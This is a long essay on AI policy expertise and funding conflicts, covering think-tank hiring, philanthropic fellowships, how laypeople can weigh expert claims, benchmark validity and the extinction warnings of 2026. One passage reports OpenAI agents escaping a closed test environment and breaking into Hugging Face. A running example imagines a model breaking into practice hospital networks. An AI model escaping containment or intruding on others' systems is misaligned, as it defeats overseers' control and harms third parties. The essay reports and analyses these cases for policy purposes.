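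One of their examples concerns two self-driving car crashes. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who study the safety of AI systems, had examined reports on both by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. As Oduro and Kneese retell it, both cars had appropriate technical safety features, but they crashed because the human operators rarely used these features or hesitated to do so. An engineer who tested only the car would have missed this danger, because finding it required studying how operators behave after hours of watching a machine that usually works without their help.

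This is good evidence that technical assessment is not enough. But investigators could attribute the crashes to the operators only after establishing that the safety features worked, which is an engineering question. Other accidents have had both technical and human causes. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the same agency found that the operator had been looking at her phone and that the company supervised its operators badly. It also found that the software had never correctly identified the victim as a pedestrian.

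Social scientists also have their own methods for finding harm. Oduro and Kneese point to large audits of housing discrimination, supported by the federal housing department, which showed that sellers and landlords treated Black buyers and tenants worse. Such an audit compares people's outcomes, so in principle it works whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, and auditors do not need to know how the algorithm works. Audits are therefore an alternative to technical testing for claims about unequal treatment. They are less useful for a danger that has not yet happened, like the one in the hospital brief, because there are no outcomes to compare.

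The brief also describes a proposal from Google DeepMind researchers to keep tests of what a model can do, which dominate safety work at present, and add studies of how people interact with the model and of its wider effects on society. For the break-in model, the technical test would still come first, and the added studies might cover whether criminals can use the model in practice and whether hospitals recover quickly from an attack.

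The brief cites three works for its claim that early research has found significantly better outcomes where developers used sociotechnical approaches, but they don't support a claim that strong. They are a theoretical chapter and two books, one about racism in search engines and one about the surveillance of truck drivers. All three are serious works, but none compares projects that had social scientists with similar projects that did not. The effect of social scientists on results is still largely unmeasured, as is the effect of engineers in think tanks.

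### What governance work requires

A former machine-learning engineer who moved into AI governance has argued that the work doesn't require a technical background. In the engineer's experience, it helps to know how companies train, test and release models, what the engineers there are like, and where they get their news. An online course in machine learning teaches none of this, and a few friends who work as engineers are a better source. These friends provide something close to what sociologists call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do their work.

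The engineer does set a minimum, and illustrates it with watermarking. A policy adviser should be able to read a few papers on the subject and come away knowing what a watermark does and that nobody yet has a method with a record of working reliably. Advisers get into trouble when they recommend watermarking but could not name a single method or say how well it works. On this view they need to read a little below the surface, and they don't need to have built a watermark. (The engineer hadn't built one either.)

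This seems right for a brief that only has to avoid recommending a tool that doesn't exist. An adviser who met the standard would also have avoided some of the unworkable requirements described earlier. The standard works less well when papers disagree. If one research group reports that its watermark survives paraphrasing and another reports removing it, the adviser has to judge whether the first group tried hard enough to break its own method. The engineer may also underestimate how much past experience helps in reading "a few papers". The note was a quick opinion, and its author admitted leaving many of its claims unjustified.

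Another practitioner, who counted 3.6 researchers for every advocate, thinks the big funders of AI safety work cannot judge proposals for political advocacy because they employ so few people who have done any. He used public biographies and LinkedIn profiles to classify the grant staff of five funders. He counted a person with several years of experience in politics or government, including some direct persuasion, as one expert, a borderline case as half, and a person with about a year of internships or side projects as 0.15. He found one clear expert, five borderline cases and ten people with slight experience, for a total of 5. The equivalent total for people with a background in academic-style research was 19.

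He concludes that funders favour research because the funders are themselves researchers. That may be part of the explanation, but US tax law also restricts lobbying by charities, which gives cautious funders another reason to prefer research. One of these funders had declined to support his advocacy group, so he is not a neutral judge. Some of his borderline cases were jobs that nobody had yet filled.

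He uses "academic-style research" to mean reading and writing long, abstract documents. Plenty of policy researchers with no technical training do that, so his argument also has little to do with engineers. Replacing a think tank's machine-learning staff with philosophers might not make it any better at getting a bill through Congress.

In fact his reasoning supports hiring technical staff. He has degrees in political science and law, but when he ran his group he hired people with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill and usually followed their advice, because he knew his academic knowledge was no substitute for that experience. For the same reason, a lawyer should defer to someone who has run model evaluations about what an evaluation measured. He also distrusts the outside political experts whom funders consult, because the funders can ignore them without consequence. A think tank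 can ignore technical advisers in much the same way if they have no authority over its decisions.

### What other experts cannot supply

Suppose the think tank behind the hospital brief took all of this advice and hired a specialist in ransomware gangs, a sociologist who has studied hospital IT departments and a former congressional aide. The brief would be much better. It would explain which hospitals criminals were likely to attack and how staff would cope, and its recommendation might survive a committee vote. But none of the new staff could tell whether the model had really broken into thirty practice networks or whether the solutions were in its training data. If they were, the think tank would have carefully analysed a danger for which it had no evidence.

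The best reply to the arguments in this section is that they show policy work also needs other kinds of expertise, but give no reason to think that people can judge capability claims without technical help. A serious mistake in either the technical or the social part of a risk claim can invalidate it, and expertise in one part does not make up for ignorance of the other.

Most people who think technical training is overrated would accept that policy work needs technical expertise. Mittelsteadt wrote that technologists are needed and that most governance structures have too little technical capacity. He cited a survey in which 87% of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. His remedies include training non-technical officials in AI and giving diplomats several years to study a particular technology, which suggests he thinks they need technical knowledge. Oduro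 and Kneese say they do not mean to devalue technical work. The survey by Reuel and colleagues is the main evidence for hiring more technical staff, but engineers alone cannot fill at least one of the gaps it includes, the missing definition of fairness.

They still disagree about hiring. Oduro and Kneese want government agencies to create some jobs for people whose expertise is purely in the humanities or social sciences. Mittelsteadt wants Congress to stop reserving leadership roles for technologists. Both proposals leave room for engineers in the same office, although every organisation can pay only a limited number of salaries.

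Which expert an organisation should hire next depends on the expertise it already has. Mittelsteadt argued for a balance of expertise when writing about government bodies that he believed had too many technologists. At Americans for Responsible Innovation, people from government far outnumber people with engineering experience, so his argument implies that it should hire an engineer.

### Who leads American AI policy in 2026

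Mittelsteadt's description of technologists in charge no longer fits the White House. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who had worked on software products, shaped the administration's AI action plan but left in the summer of 2026 to start an outside institution for AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). By then the main coordinator on AI was Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, who had made her career running political campaigns. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes her as the "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months.

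In October President Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar and head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026). He has an undergraduate degree in engineering but spent most of his career as a corporate lawyer. The other members included Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Chief of Staff Wiles, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (cited in Xinhua, *美国国家情报总监出任白宫AI事务主管*, 2026). None of them is known for building or testing AI systems. A month later Stephen Miller, a political adviser best known for his work on immigration, replaced Wiles as chief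 of staff (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*, 2026).

Nobody outside government can easily repeat the count of the National AI Advisory Committee. The first members' terms ended by April 2025. None of the four people who joined in September 2024, including a former acting head of the federal personnel office, had a job title that suggested AI research. In July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* listed no forthcoming meetings and told readers to write in for the names of current members.

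Mittelsteadt's view of company leaders has held up better. On 29 September 2026 Trump brought the heads of several technology companies to the White House to sign promises about the safety of their most advanced models. Xinhua reports that these promises are voluntary and have no legal force. Clayton's group is also supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That is about as broad a range of views as Mittelsteadt could have asked for. The group has 120 days, until early 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its leaders will have to rely on others for claims about what AI can do.

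## The case that independence matters more than training

Most people with the expertise to advise a government task force on AI's capabilities work for an AI company, own shares in one, or depend on a donor with firm views about AI. Hiring more of them could therefore make the advice more skilled but less trustworthy. An engineer who joins a think tank from OpenAI may know how a test works, but may also own shares in the company, have friends there and hope to return. If this is the main danger, the aide with the hospital brief should find out who pays its author before worrying that the author trained in law.

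People with a stake in the outcome can mislead without lying. An expert from the company could truthfully tell the aide that the model failed to enter twenty of the fifty practice networks, while an expert from a campaign group could truthfully say that it entered thirty. Expertise can make this bias harder to detect, because someone who knows the experiment well has more of these facts to choose from and knows which ones a layperson won't think to ask about.

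### Money from the industry

In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI spent $6 million between them, according to Transformer. These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, and nobody outside the companies knows how much went on AI. Technology companies also spent heavily before AI became a major subject in Congress. In 2022 Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023).

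Legislators know what a lobbyist wants, and any aide can see the bias that Hammond pointed out in Nvidia's advice on chip exports. Bias is harder to see when company money reaches Congress through a respected third party.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed AI specialists in congressional offices with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, as Politico reported in December 2023. The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, a Korean account of that story, describes a fear that the companies were trying to shape the rules for their own businesses. AAAS has continued the fellowship, and for 2025–26 it chose six people from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025). One of the six, Guenevere Chen, is an associate professor of electrical engineering in Texas.

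A company that donates to AAAS has little direct influence over someone like Chen, who has a university post to return to. A fellow who hoped to work for a donor afterwards might be more reluctant to offend it, though this is speculation. According to Transformer, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on the technology industry for expertise when it could hire people itself.

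Companies also meet aides directly. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the ITI Institute, a technology industry non-profit, flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and the aides included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Talking to engineers is a sensible way for an aide with a history degree to learn about AI, but on a trip like this the hosts choose which engineers the aide meets.

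University experts are not necessarily independent of the AI industry. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* examines a private meeting on AI that Representative Ro Khanna held with academics in February 2024, and concludes that people with ties to the industry dominated it. One was Fei-Fei Li, who used to work at Google and co-directs a Stanford institute that Google and Microsoft support. Those ties are real, but a rule strict enough to exclude her would also exclude a large share of the field's leading researchers. The watchdog has also had backers with an interest in its work. It began as the Google Transparency Project, and in 2016 Oracle, which was then suing Google, acknowledged being one of its funders.

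### The Horizon fellowship

The best-known dispute about money in AI policy concerns Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its founders and many of its early staff were sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Many effective altruists think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the foundation has given more than $580 million to build a field of researchers who study that possibility.

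In January 2022 the foundation committed $2,869,940 to train a class of fellows and place them in full-time jobs related to AI or biosecurity policy, according to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch CSET, ran the programme. He then turned it into a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

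Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing work on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In Lazzaro's retelling, each of those three had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

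Some critics suspected a commercial motive. Open Philanthropy had given $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who long led the foundation's work on AI, had sat on OpenAI's board and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who had asked what the warnings of catastrophe were based on, told Politico that limits on who could work on "risky" AI would favour the companies already in the lead. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help their smaller rivals.

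Both men were making an economic claim that doesn't depend on who funds whom. SB 1047 provided a partial test of it a year later. The California bill covered only developers who could afford the largest training runs, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them from competition. But the bill did not require licences, which Sam Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023, so Venkatasubramanian could still be right about licensing. The episode also shows that self-interest explains little by itself, because critics can cite it whether a company supports a rule or opposes it.

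Other critics feared that the foundation's fellows would draw Congress towards speculative future dangers and away from harm that AI was already doing. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot responded that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their host offices decide what to work on. Asked about fellows from large AI companies, he said that former employees are sometimes among the companies' sharpest critics.

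His answer is reasonable about what happens after a fellow arrives, but a donor can influence policy earlier by deciding which subjects the fellowship covers and who recruits for it. He also said that he had run the programme independently from the start. However, Open Philanthropy announced the first fifteen people as "our fellows" in "our Technology Policy Fellowship", so outsiders understandably saw the two as closely connected. Horizon has since found other donors, though the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent body.

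The Washington Examiner counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme does not obviously favour a party. It also reports some suggestive cases of influence on policy. Two fellows worked on controls on advanced chip exports to China, which many effective altruists support, and both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for such chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped with it. National security conservatives also support these controls, so Banks may well have wanted the bill anyway.

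Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. His description fits the AAAS programme better than Horizon, whose main donor made his money from Facebook and whose fellows include people who have never worked in the industry. The newspaper also found fellows who had published essays against heavy regulation and the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. These essays are evidence against a strict loyalty test, although a programme could accept a few dissenters and still lean one way.

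### The White House case

The best-documented allegation concerns CSET. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits, to bring in Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

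The documents partly weaken the charge by showing that the donor did not pay for Buchanan's work in the White House. Georgetown University kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. A commercial explanation also fits poorly with the timing, because CSET researchers were already recommending controls on chip technology in 2020, before Anthropic existed. AI companies also have differing interests in export controls. Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports, and Altman has argued that American companies do not lack advanced chips. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff.

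The foundation's general outlook may still have influenced export policy through the people it supported. The Washington Examiner itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them. In that case the money did not change Buchanan's opinions, but it may have given them a much larger audience. Matheny trained in economics and public health and Buchanan in war studies, so both would count as non-technical staff. An organisation that replaced its engineers with people like them would not have reduced its conflicts of interest.

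Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies in July 2024 to ask about AI staff they had borrowed under the 1970 Act, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. He warned that such staff might be serving "their organizations' funders and not the American people". One of the letters, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites the Politico article. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) included a section headed "Certifications and audits of temporary fellows". Its sponsor, Todd Young, was one of the senators whose fellows Politico had written about.

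### Whether funding changes findings

The philosopher Alvin Goldman includes interests and biases among the clues a layperson can use to choose between experts. An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. If Nvidia says that a restricted chip is too slow to train a leading model, a chip designer with no shares in Nvidia can measure its speed. Interests matter more when nobody can check. An aide who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, or close to zero, has little to judge the claim by except the speaker's reputation and motives.

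Funding clearly influences which subjects people study. The 2022 fellowship was for AI and biosecurity because Open Philanthropy cared about them. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation, wrote in 2024 that without the people it supported "policymakers would have been slower to act" on AI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Berger has a reason to think his grants work, so his claim also needs checking, but it is some evidence that the foundation influences policy.

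Critics of AI companies have donors as well. In October 2025, ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to reduce the companies' control over the technology (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025). The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, teaches congressional staff about AI "through a market-oriented lens" (*Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*). Such programmes can influence Congress without telling anyone what to conclude. If a donor pays for ten reports on catastrophic risk and none on biased hiring software, Congress will hear more about catastrophe, even if every report is accurate.

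Evidence that a funder changed what an AI policy organisation *found* might be a draft that became milder after a donor saw it, or a result that the organisation withheld. None of the reporting on Horizon, CSET or AAAS includes such a case. At least one published result went against a funder's concerns. In January 2024, RAND, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2023, published an experiment in which access to a language model made no significant difference to the quality of plans for a biological attack. One example cannot show that RAND or any other organisation is free of pressure, and outsiders would rarely learn of a report that an organisation decided not to publish.

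Medicine has better evidence because researchers can compare many trials of similar drugs. A 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, found that manufacturer-funded studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies with other funding. Differences in trial quality, as measured by the usual checks, did not explain the gap. One possible reason is that a company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or at a dose that suits it, and then report the outcome honestly.

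That possibility makes it harder to separate the choice of subject from the findings. Without falsifying anything, a company testing the break-in model could choose conditions that make it look harmless, and a campaign group could choose ones that make it look dangerous. Nobody seems to have compared AI policy reports by funder as Cochrane compared drug studies. Such a comparison would be difficult because few organisations study exactly the same question and donors tend to pick those that share their views. So there is no good evidence on whether funding distorts findings in AI policy, but experience in medicine is a reason for suspicion.

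### Investigators who depend on AI money

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI asked two outside organisations to investigate: METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

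Coefficient expects much of its future money to come from people who own shares in AI companies. By one estimate, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in charitable assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion. TNW argues that the budget for examining AI companies will therefore rise and fall with the companies' value. An investigator who relies on Anthropic shareholders might also go easy on Anthropic, or be too hard on OpenAI, its main rival, though TNW does not discuss this risk. Berger told Semafor that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

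Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who assess grants to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, past employers and investments, and to update the list at least once a year. The foundation's lawyers can then bring in an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These are sensible precautions against personal favouritism, but the public summary has no rule about the donors' holdings. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer gains personally if the shares rise, but the charity would then have more to give away.

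Redwood's investigators also depended on OpenAI for access, and a different donor would not have changed that. A public body with secure funding and a legal right to enter the company would have been more independent than Redwood and METR. It would still have needed people who could use technical records to work out what the agents had done, and Berger says government institutes have struggled to keep such staff.

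## How a non-specialist can test a technical claim

People who argue over how many engineers a think tank needs disagree first about whether someone without technical training can have good reason to accept or reject a technical claim. If not, a think tank without technical staff can only pass on other people's opinions. But if non-specialists can judge such claims, hiring engineers is one remedy among several, and the aide with the hospital brief can do something useful before the deadline. Philosophers and sociologists studied this problem long before anyone lobbied about AI, and their work suggests that an outsider can often judge whom to believe, but with less certainty than a specialist and only with the right kinds of evidence.

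### Specialists also depend on trust

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out that scientists take much of what they know on trust. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have done the whole experiment, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. If people may believe only what they have checked themselves, nobody had good grounds for believing the result, including the physicists who produced it. Hardwig thought it more sensible to accept that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if they have good reason to think someone else has it.

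He also concluded that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves will sometimes hold less reasonable beliefs than people who defer to experts. An aide who spent two days trying to work out from first principles whether an AI model could break into a hospital network would probably do worse than one who called a security researcher.

Technical staff also have to rely on others. An engineer who trains language models has to trust a biologist about whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work. So the lawyer who wrote the hospital brief did nothing wrong merely by relying on others. But trust is reasonable only if the other person is competent and honest, and Hardwig's argument gives an outsider little help in judging that, especially when two specialists disagree.

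### Choosing between two experts

Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose the aide phones two security researchers, and one thinks the break-in test revealed a serious danger to hospitals while the other thinks the practice networks were too easy for the result to mean anything. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could help the aide choose between them, and each has a weakness.

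The aide can start with the experts' arguments. A layperson cannot check many of their statements, which Goldman called esoteric, but can often see whether one side has answered the other. If the first researcher explains which real hospitals the practice networks copied, and the second just repeats that the networks were too easy, that counts slightly in favour of the first. However, a fluent speaker can seem to win without being right. Asking both researchers to reply in writing reduces this advantage, though specialists can also write convincing answers that another specialist would recognise as nonsense.

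Agreement among other experts is useful only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Suppose each expert answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and a non-specialist starts out thinking yes and no equally likely. One expert who says yes raises the probability of yes to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Each further expert who independently says yes multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three experts in total bring the probability to about 93%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability stays at 70%.

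A majority can even be on the less likely side. Suppose one expert says yes, four others copy that answer, and two more work independently and say no. The odds of yes are then 7/3 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 3/7, a probability of 30%, although the vote was five to two. Goldman's test is whether the followers would have agreed with their leader even if the leader had been wrong. If so, their agreement adds no evidence. Few experts copy this blindly, and one who is good at choosing whom to copy does add a little. Still, ten policy briefs that warn about the same ability may all cite one experiment, so the aide should count experiments rather than briefs. Doing so means following the references, which takes patience but no knowledge of machine learning.

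The aide can also look at the experts' degrees, prizes, posts and recommendations from colleagues. These usually relate to a broader or neighbouring field rather than to the specific question. For example, a Turing Award for work on neural networks is not evidence that the winner understands hospital IT.

Non-specialists can't easily use interests and biases to choose between two experts when both have them. Goldman also worried about biases that a whole field shares. Agreement within such a field is weaker evidence than it looks, and an outsider may have no unbiased expert to ask.

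Laypeople can avoid some of these problems by checking an expert's track record. Goldman's example was an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson cannot check the calculation but can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. Someone with a long series of correct predictions probably knows something about the subject, even if the layperson cannot follow the reasoning. This test is harder to apply to AI risk. Predictions of human extinction cannot be scored in time for the result to be useful, and few AI experts have made enough precise predictions to be scored fairly, although researchers have begun to collect them in forecasting studies.

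Goldman offered no formula for combining the five sources of evidence, and he claimed only that laypeople can sometimes have good reason to prefer one expert over another. A useful next step for the aide would be to ask each researcher what the other got wrong, and then to ask someone with no connection to either.

### Learning a field by talking to its members

Outsiders can improve their judgement by spending time with specialists. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the result interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it. They think interactional expertise comes mostly from long conversation with practitioners, and that reading alone is a poor substitute.

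Collins tested this on himself. Since the 1970s he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as stars colliding. *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006), by Collins, Evans and their colleagues, describes the test. A physicist in the field wrote seven questions that needed no mathematics. One asked whether a laser detector could pick up a wave that made a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. A second physicist from the field and Collins each wrote answers. Nine more physicists then read both sets and tried to identify their colleague's. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

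The team also ran a version with colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among others who talk about colour. They could pass as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who have heard little conversation about it, could not pass as people who have it. This supports the idea that immersion in such conversation explains the different results.

The physics test was very small, with one sociologist and nine judges, who could not ask follow-up questions. Seven judges were undecided, which shows that the two sets of answers were hard to tell apart but not that the two men knew the same things. More importantly, the test measured whether Collins could talk like a physicist, not whether he could tell a sound result from an unsound one, as a policy analyst must. He had also followed the field for about three decades, far longer than any policy fellowship lasts.

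Through such contact, a non-specialist can learn which papers a field takes seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the search for gravitational waves, co-wrote a journal article that reported evidence of them. Collins knew from talking to other physicists that they ignored it because they had stopped believing Weber's results long before. An outsider with only the article would have seen a famous author, a proper journal and a lot of mathematics. Similarly, an analyst who knows AI researchers may hear that a benchmark's answers have leaked into training data before anyone publishes this. But the analyst may also pick up the researchers' shared assumptions and hesitate to criticise friends.

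### The Stanford guide

An aide with only two days to assess a claim needs questions to ask straight away. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests three: What exactly is the claim? What did the test measure? Does the result support the claim?

A reader first has to decide whether the claim is about something measurable, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. A model that scores highly in arithmetic can probably replace a calculator, but the score is poor evidence that the model is intelligent. Claims about abstract qualities need much more support, yet companies often base them on narrow tests.

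Validity is how well a test result supports the claim drawn from it. For the third question, the guide divides validity into five kinds, and the right-hand column applies each kind to the hospital brief.

| Kind of validity | Question | In the break-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Did it include old medical devices as well as office computers? |
| Criterion | Do the results agree with an established standard? | Do professional human testers find the same networks easy and hard? |
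| Construct | Does the test measure the intended ability? | Did the model find its own way in, or remember a published solution? |
| External | Would the result hold elsewhere? | Would it succeed where staff watch for intruders? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the result? | Would a law based on it burden harmless models, or miss dangerous ones? |

Salaudeen and colleagues demonstrate the method on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score only 65%. They grade three claims someone might make about a model with a high score. The claim that it can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those sciences is mostly justified. The claim that it can answer hard questions in specialised sciences generally needs more evidence, for instance from medicine and engineering and from questions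 without a list of options. The claim that it can reason at graduate level is largely unsupported. They call their grades subjective, and they don't report testing whether the guide improves policymakers' judgements.

The guide helps a reader find unsupported claims, but an unsupported claim may still be true. For example, the guide warned against inferring expert mathematical reasoning from success at Olympiad problems. The warning fit the evidence at the time, but AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A legislator who had taken "unsupported" to mean "untrue" would have been badly unprepared for this.

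### What a score of 74.2% shows

In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Suppose a policy brief cites this as proof that the model has expert-level ability. Expert-level ability is abstract, so the reader should look closely at what the test contains.

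*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) describes the original version of the test. Specialists wrote about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Each question has a short answer that a grader can mark right or wrong. The best model at that point scored 8% on the full set, so the rise to 74.2% is strong evidence of progress on questions of this type.

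The questions cover an impressive range of subjects, although about two-fifths are mathematical. But experts also do much that a short answer cannot capture, such as noticing that a client has asked the wrong question, designing an experiment, or deciding that the evidence is too thin for any answer.

It is also unclear which experts the brief refers to. A topologist might do very well on topology and know nothing about hummingbird bones. A model that scores 74.2% probably outscores any single person on the whole test, but might still do worse than the right specialist on each part. Phan and colleagues gave no human score for the complete test to check this against.

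"With tools" usually means the model could search the web and run code. Experts use such tools too, so allowing them is fair if the claim is about getting work done. If the claim is about what the model knows, the reader would also want the score without tools. Many of the questions are public, so the reader should also ask how Anthropic kept the model from finding the answers online or in its training data.

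Some of the official answers may be wrong. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions it examined. The benchmark's makers put the figure at about 18% and have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. Finding these errors required expertise in chemistry and biology, so a machine-learning engineer would be little better at it than a lawyer.

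Phan and colleagues warned that a high score on their benchmark would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently. Anyone who reads their paper can find that limit, and a brief that respected it would be accurate.

Even the accurate version leaves out how often a model fails at easy things, because the test contains only very hard questions. A model might solve problems that most professors can't and still misread a simple diagram, or get a question right once and wrong the next time.

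Small error rates matter in work with many steps. If a job has 20 easy steps and a model has an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, it will finish without a mistake only about 54% of the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). This is not an estimate for a real job, because real mistakes are not independent and models can often correct their own. But a hospital that wants to use the model for drug orders needs to know how often the model gets simple things wrong, and a score on very hard questions gives almost no information about that.

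### The extinction warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Hajdari, 2026). He wrote online that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to PBS, he also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed. Axios reported that he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under human control.

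Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified to the Senate in 2023, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. Most of the public and most of Congress faced Goldman's problem because they could not check either side's reasoning.

Other experts agreed with Coxon. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction. Yoshua Bengio had issued a similar warning in May, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

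These people's views are less independent than the results of separate experiments would be. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all worked at one company, and researchers in this field have read and debated one another for years. Christiano's statement probably deserves more weight than the others because it departs from his earlier view. He had long expected AI to develop gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But he announced his change of mind as he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee.

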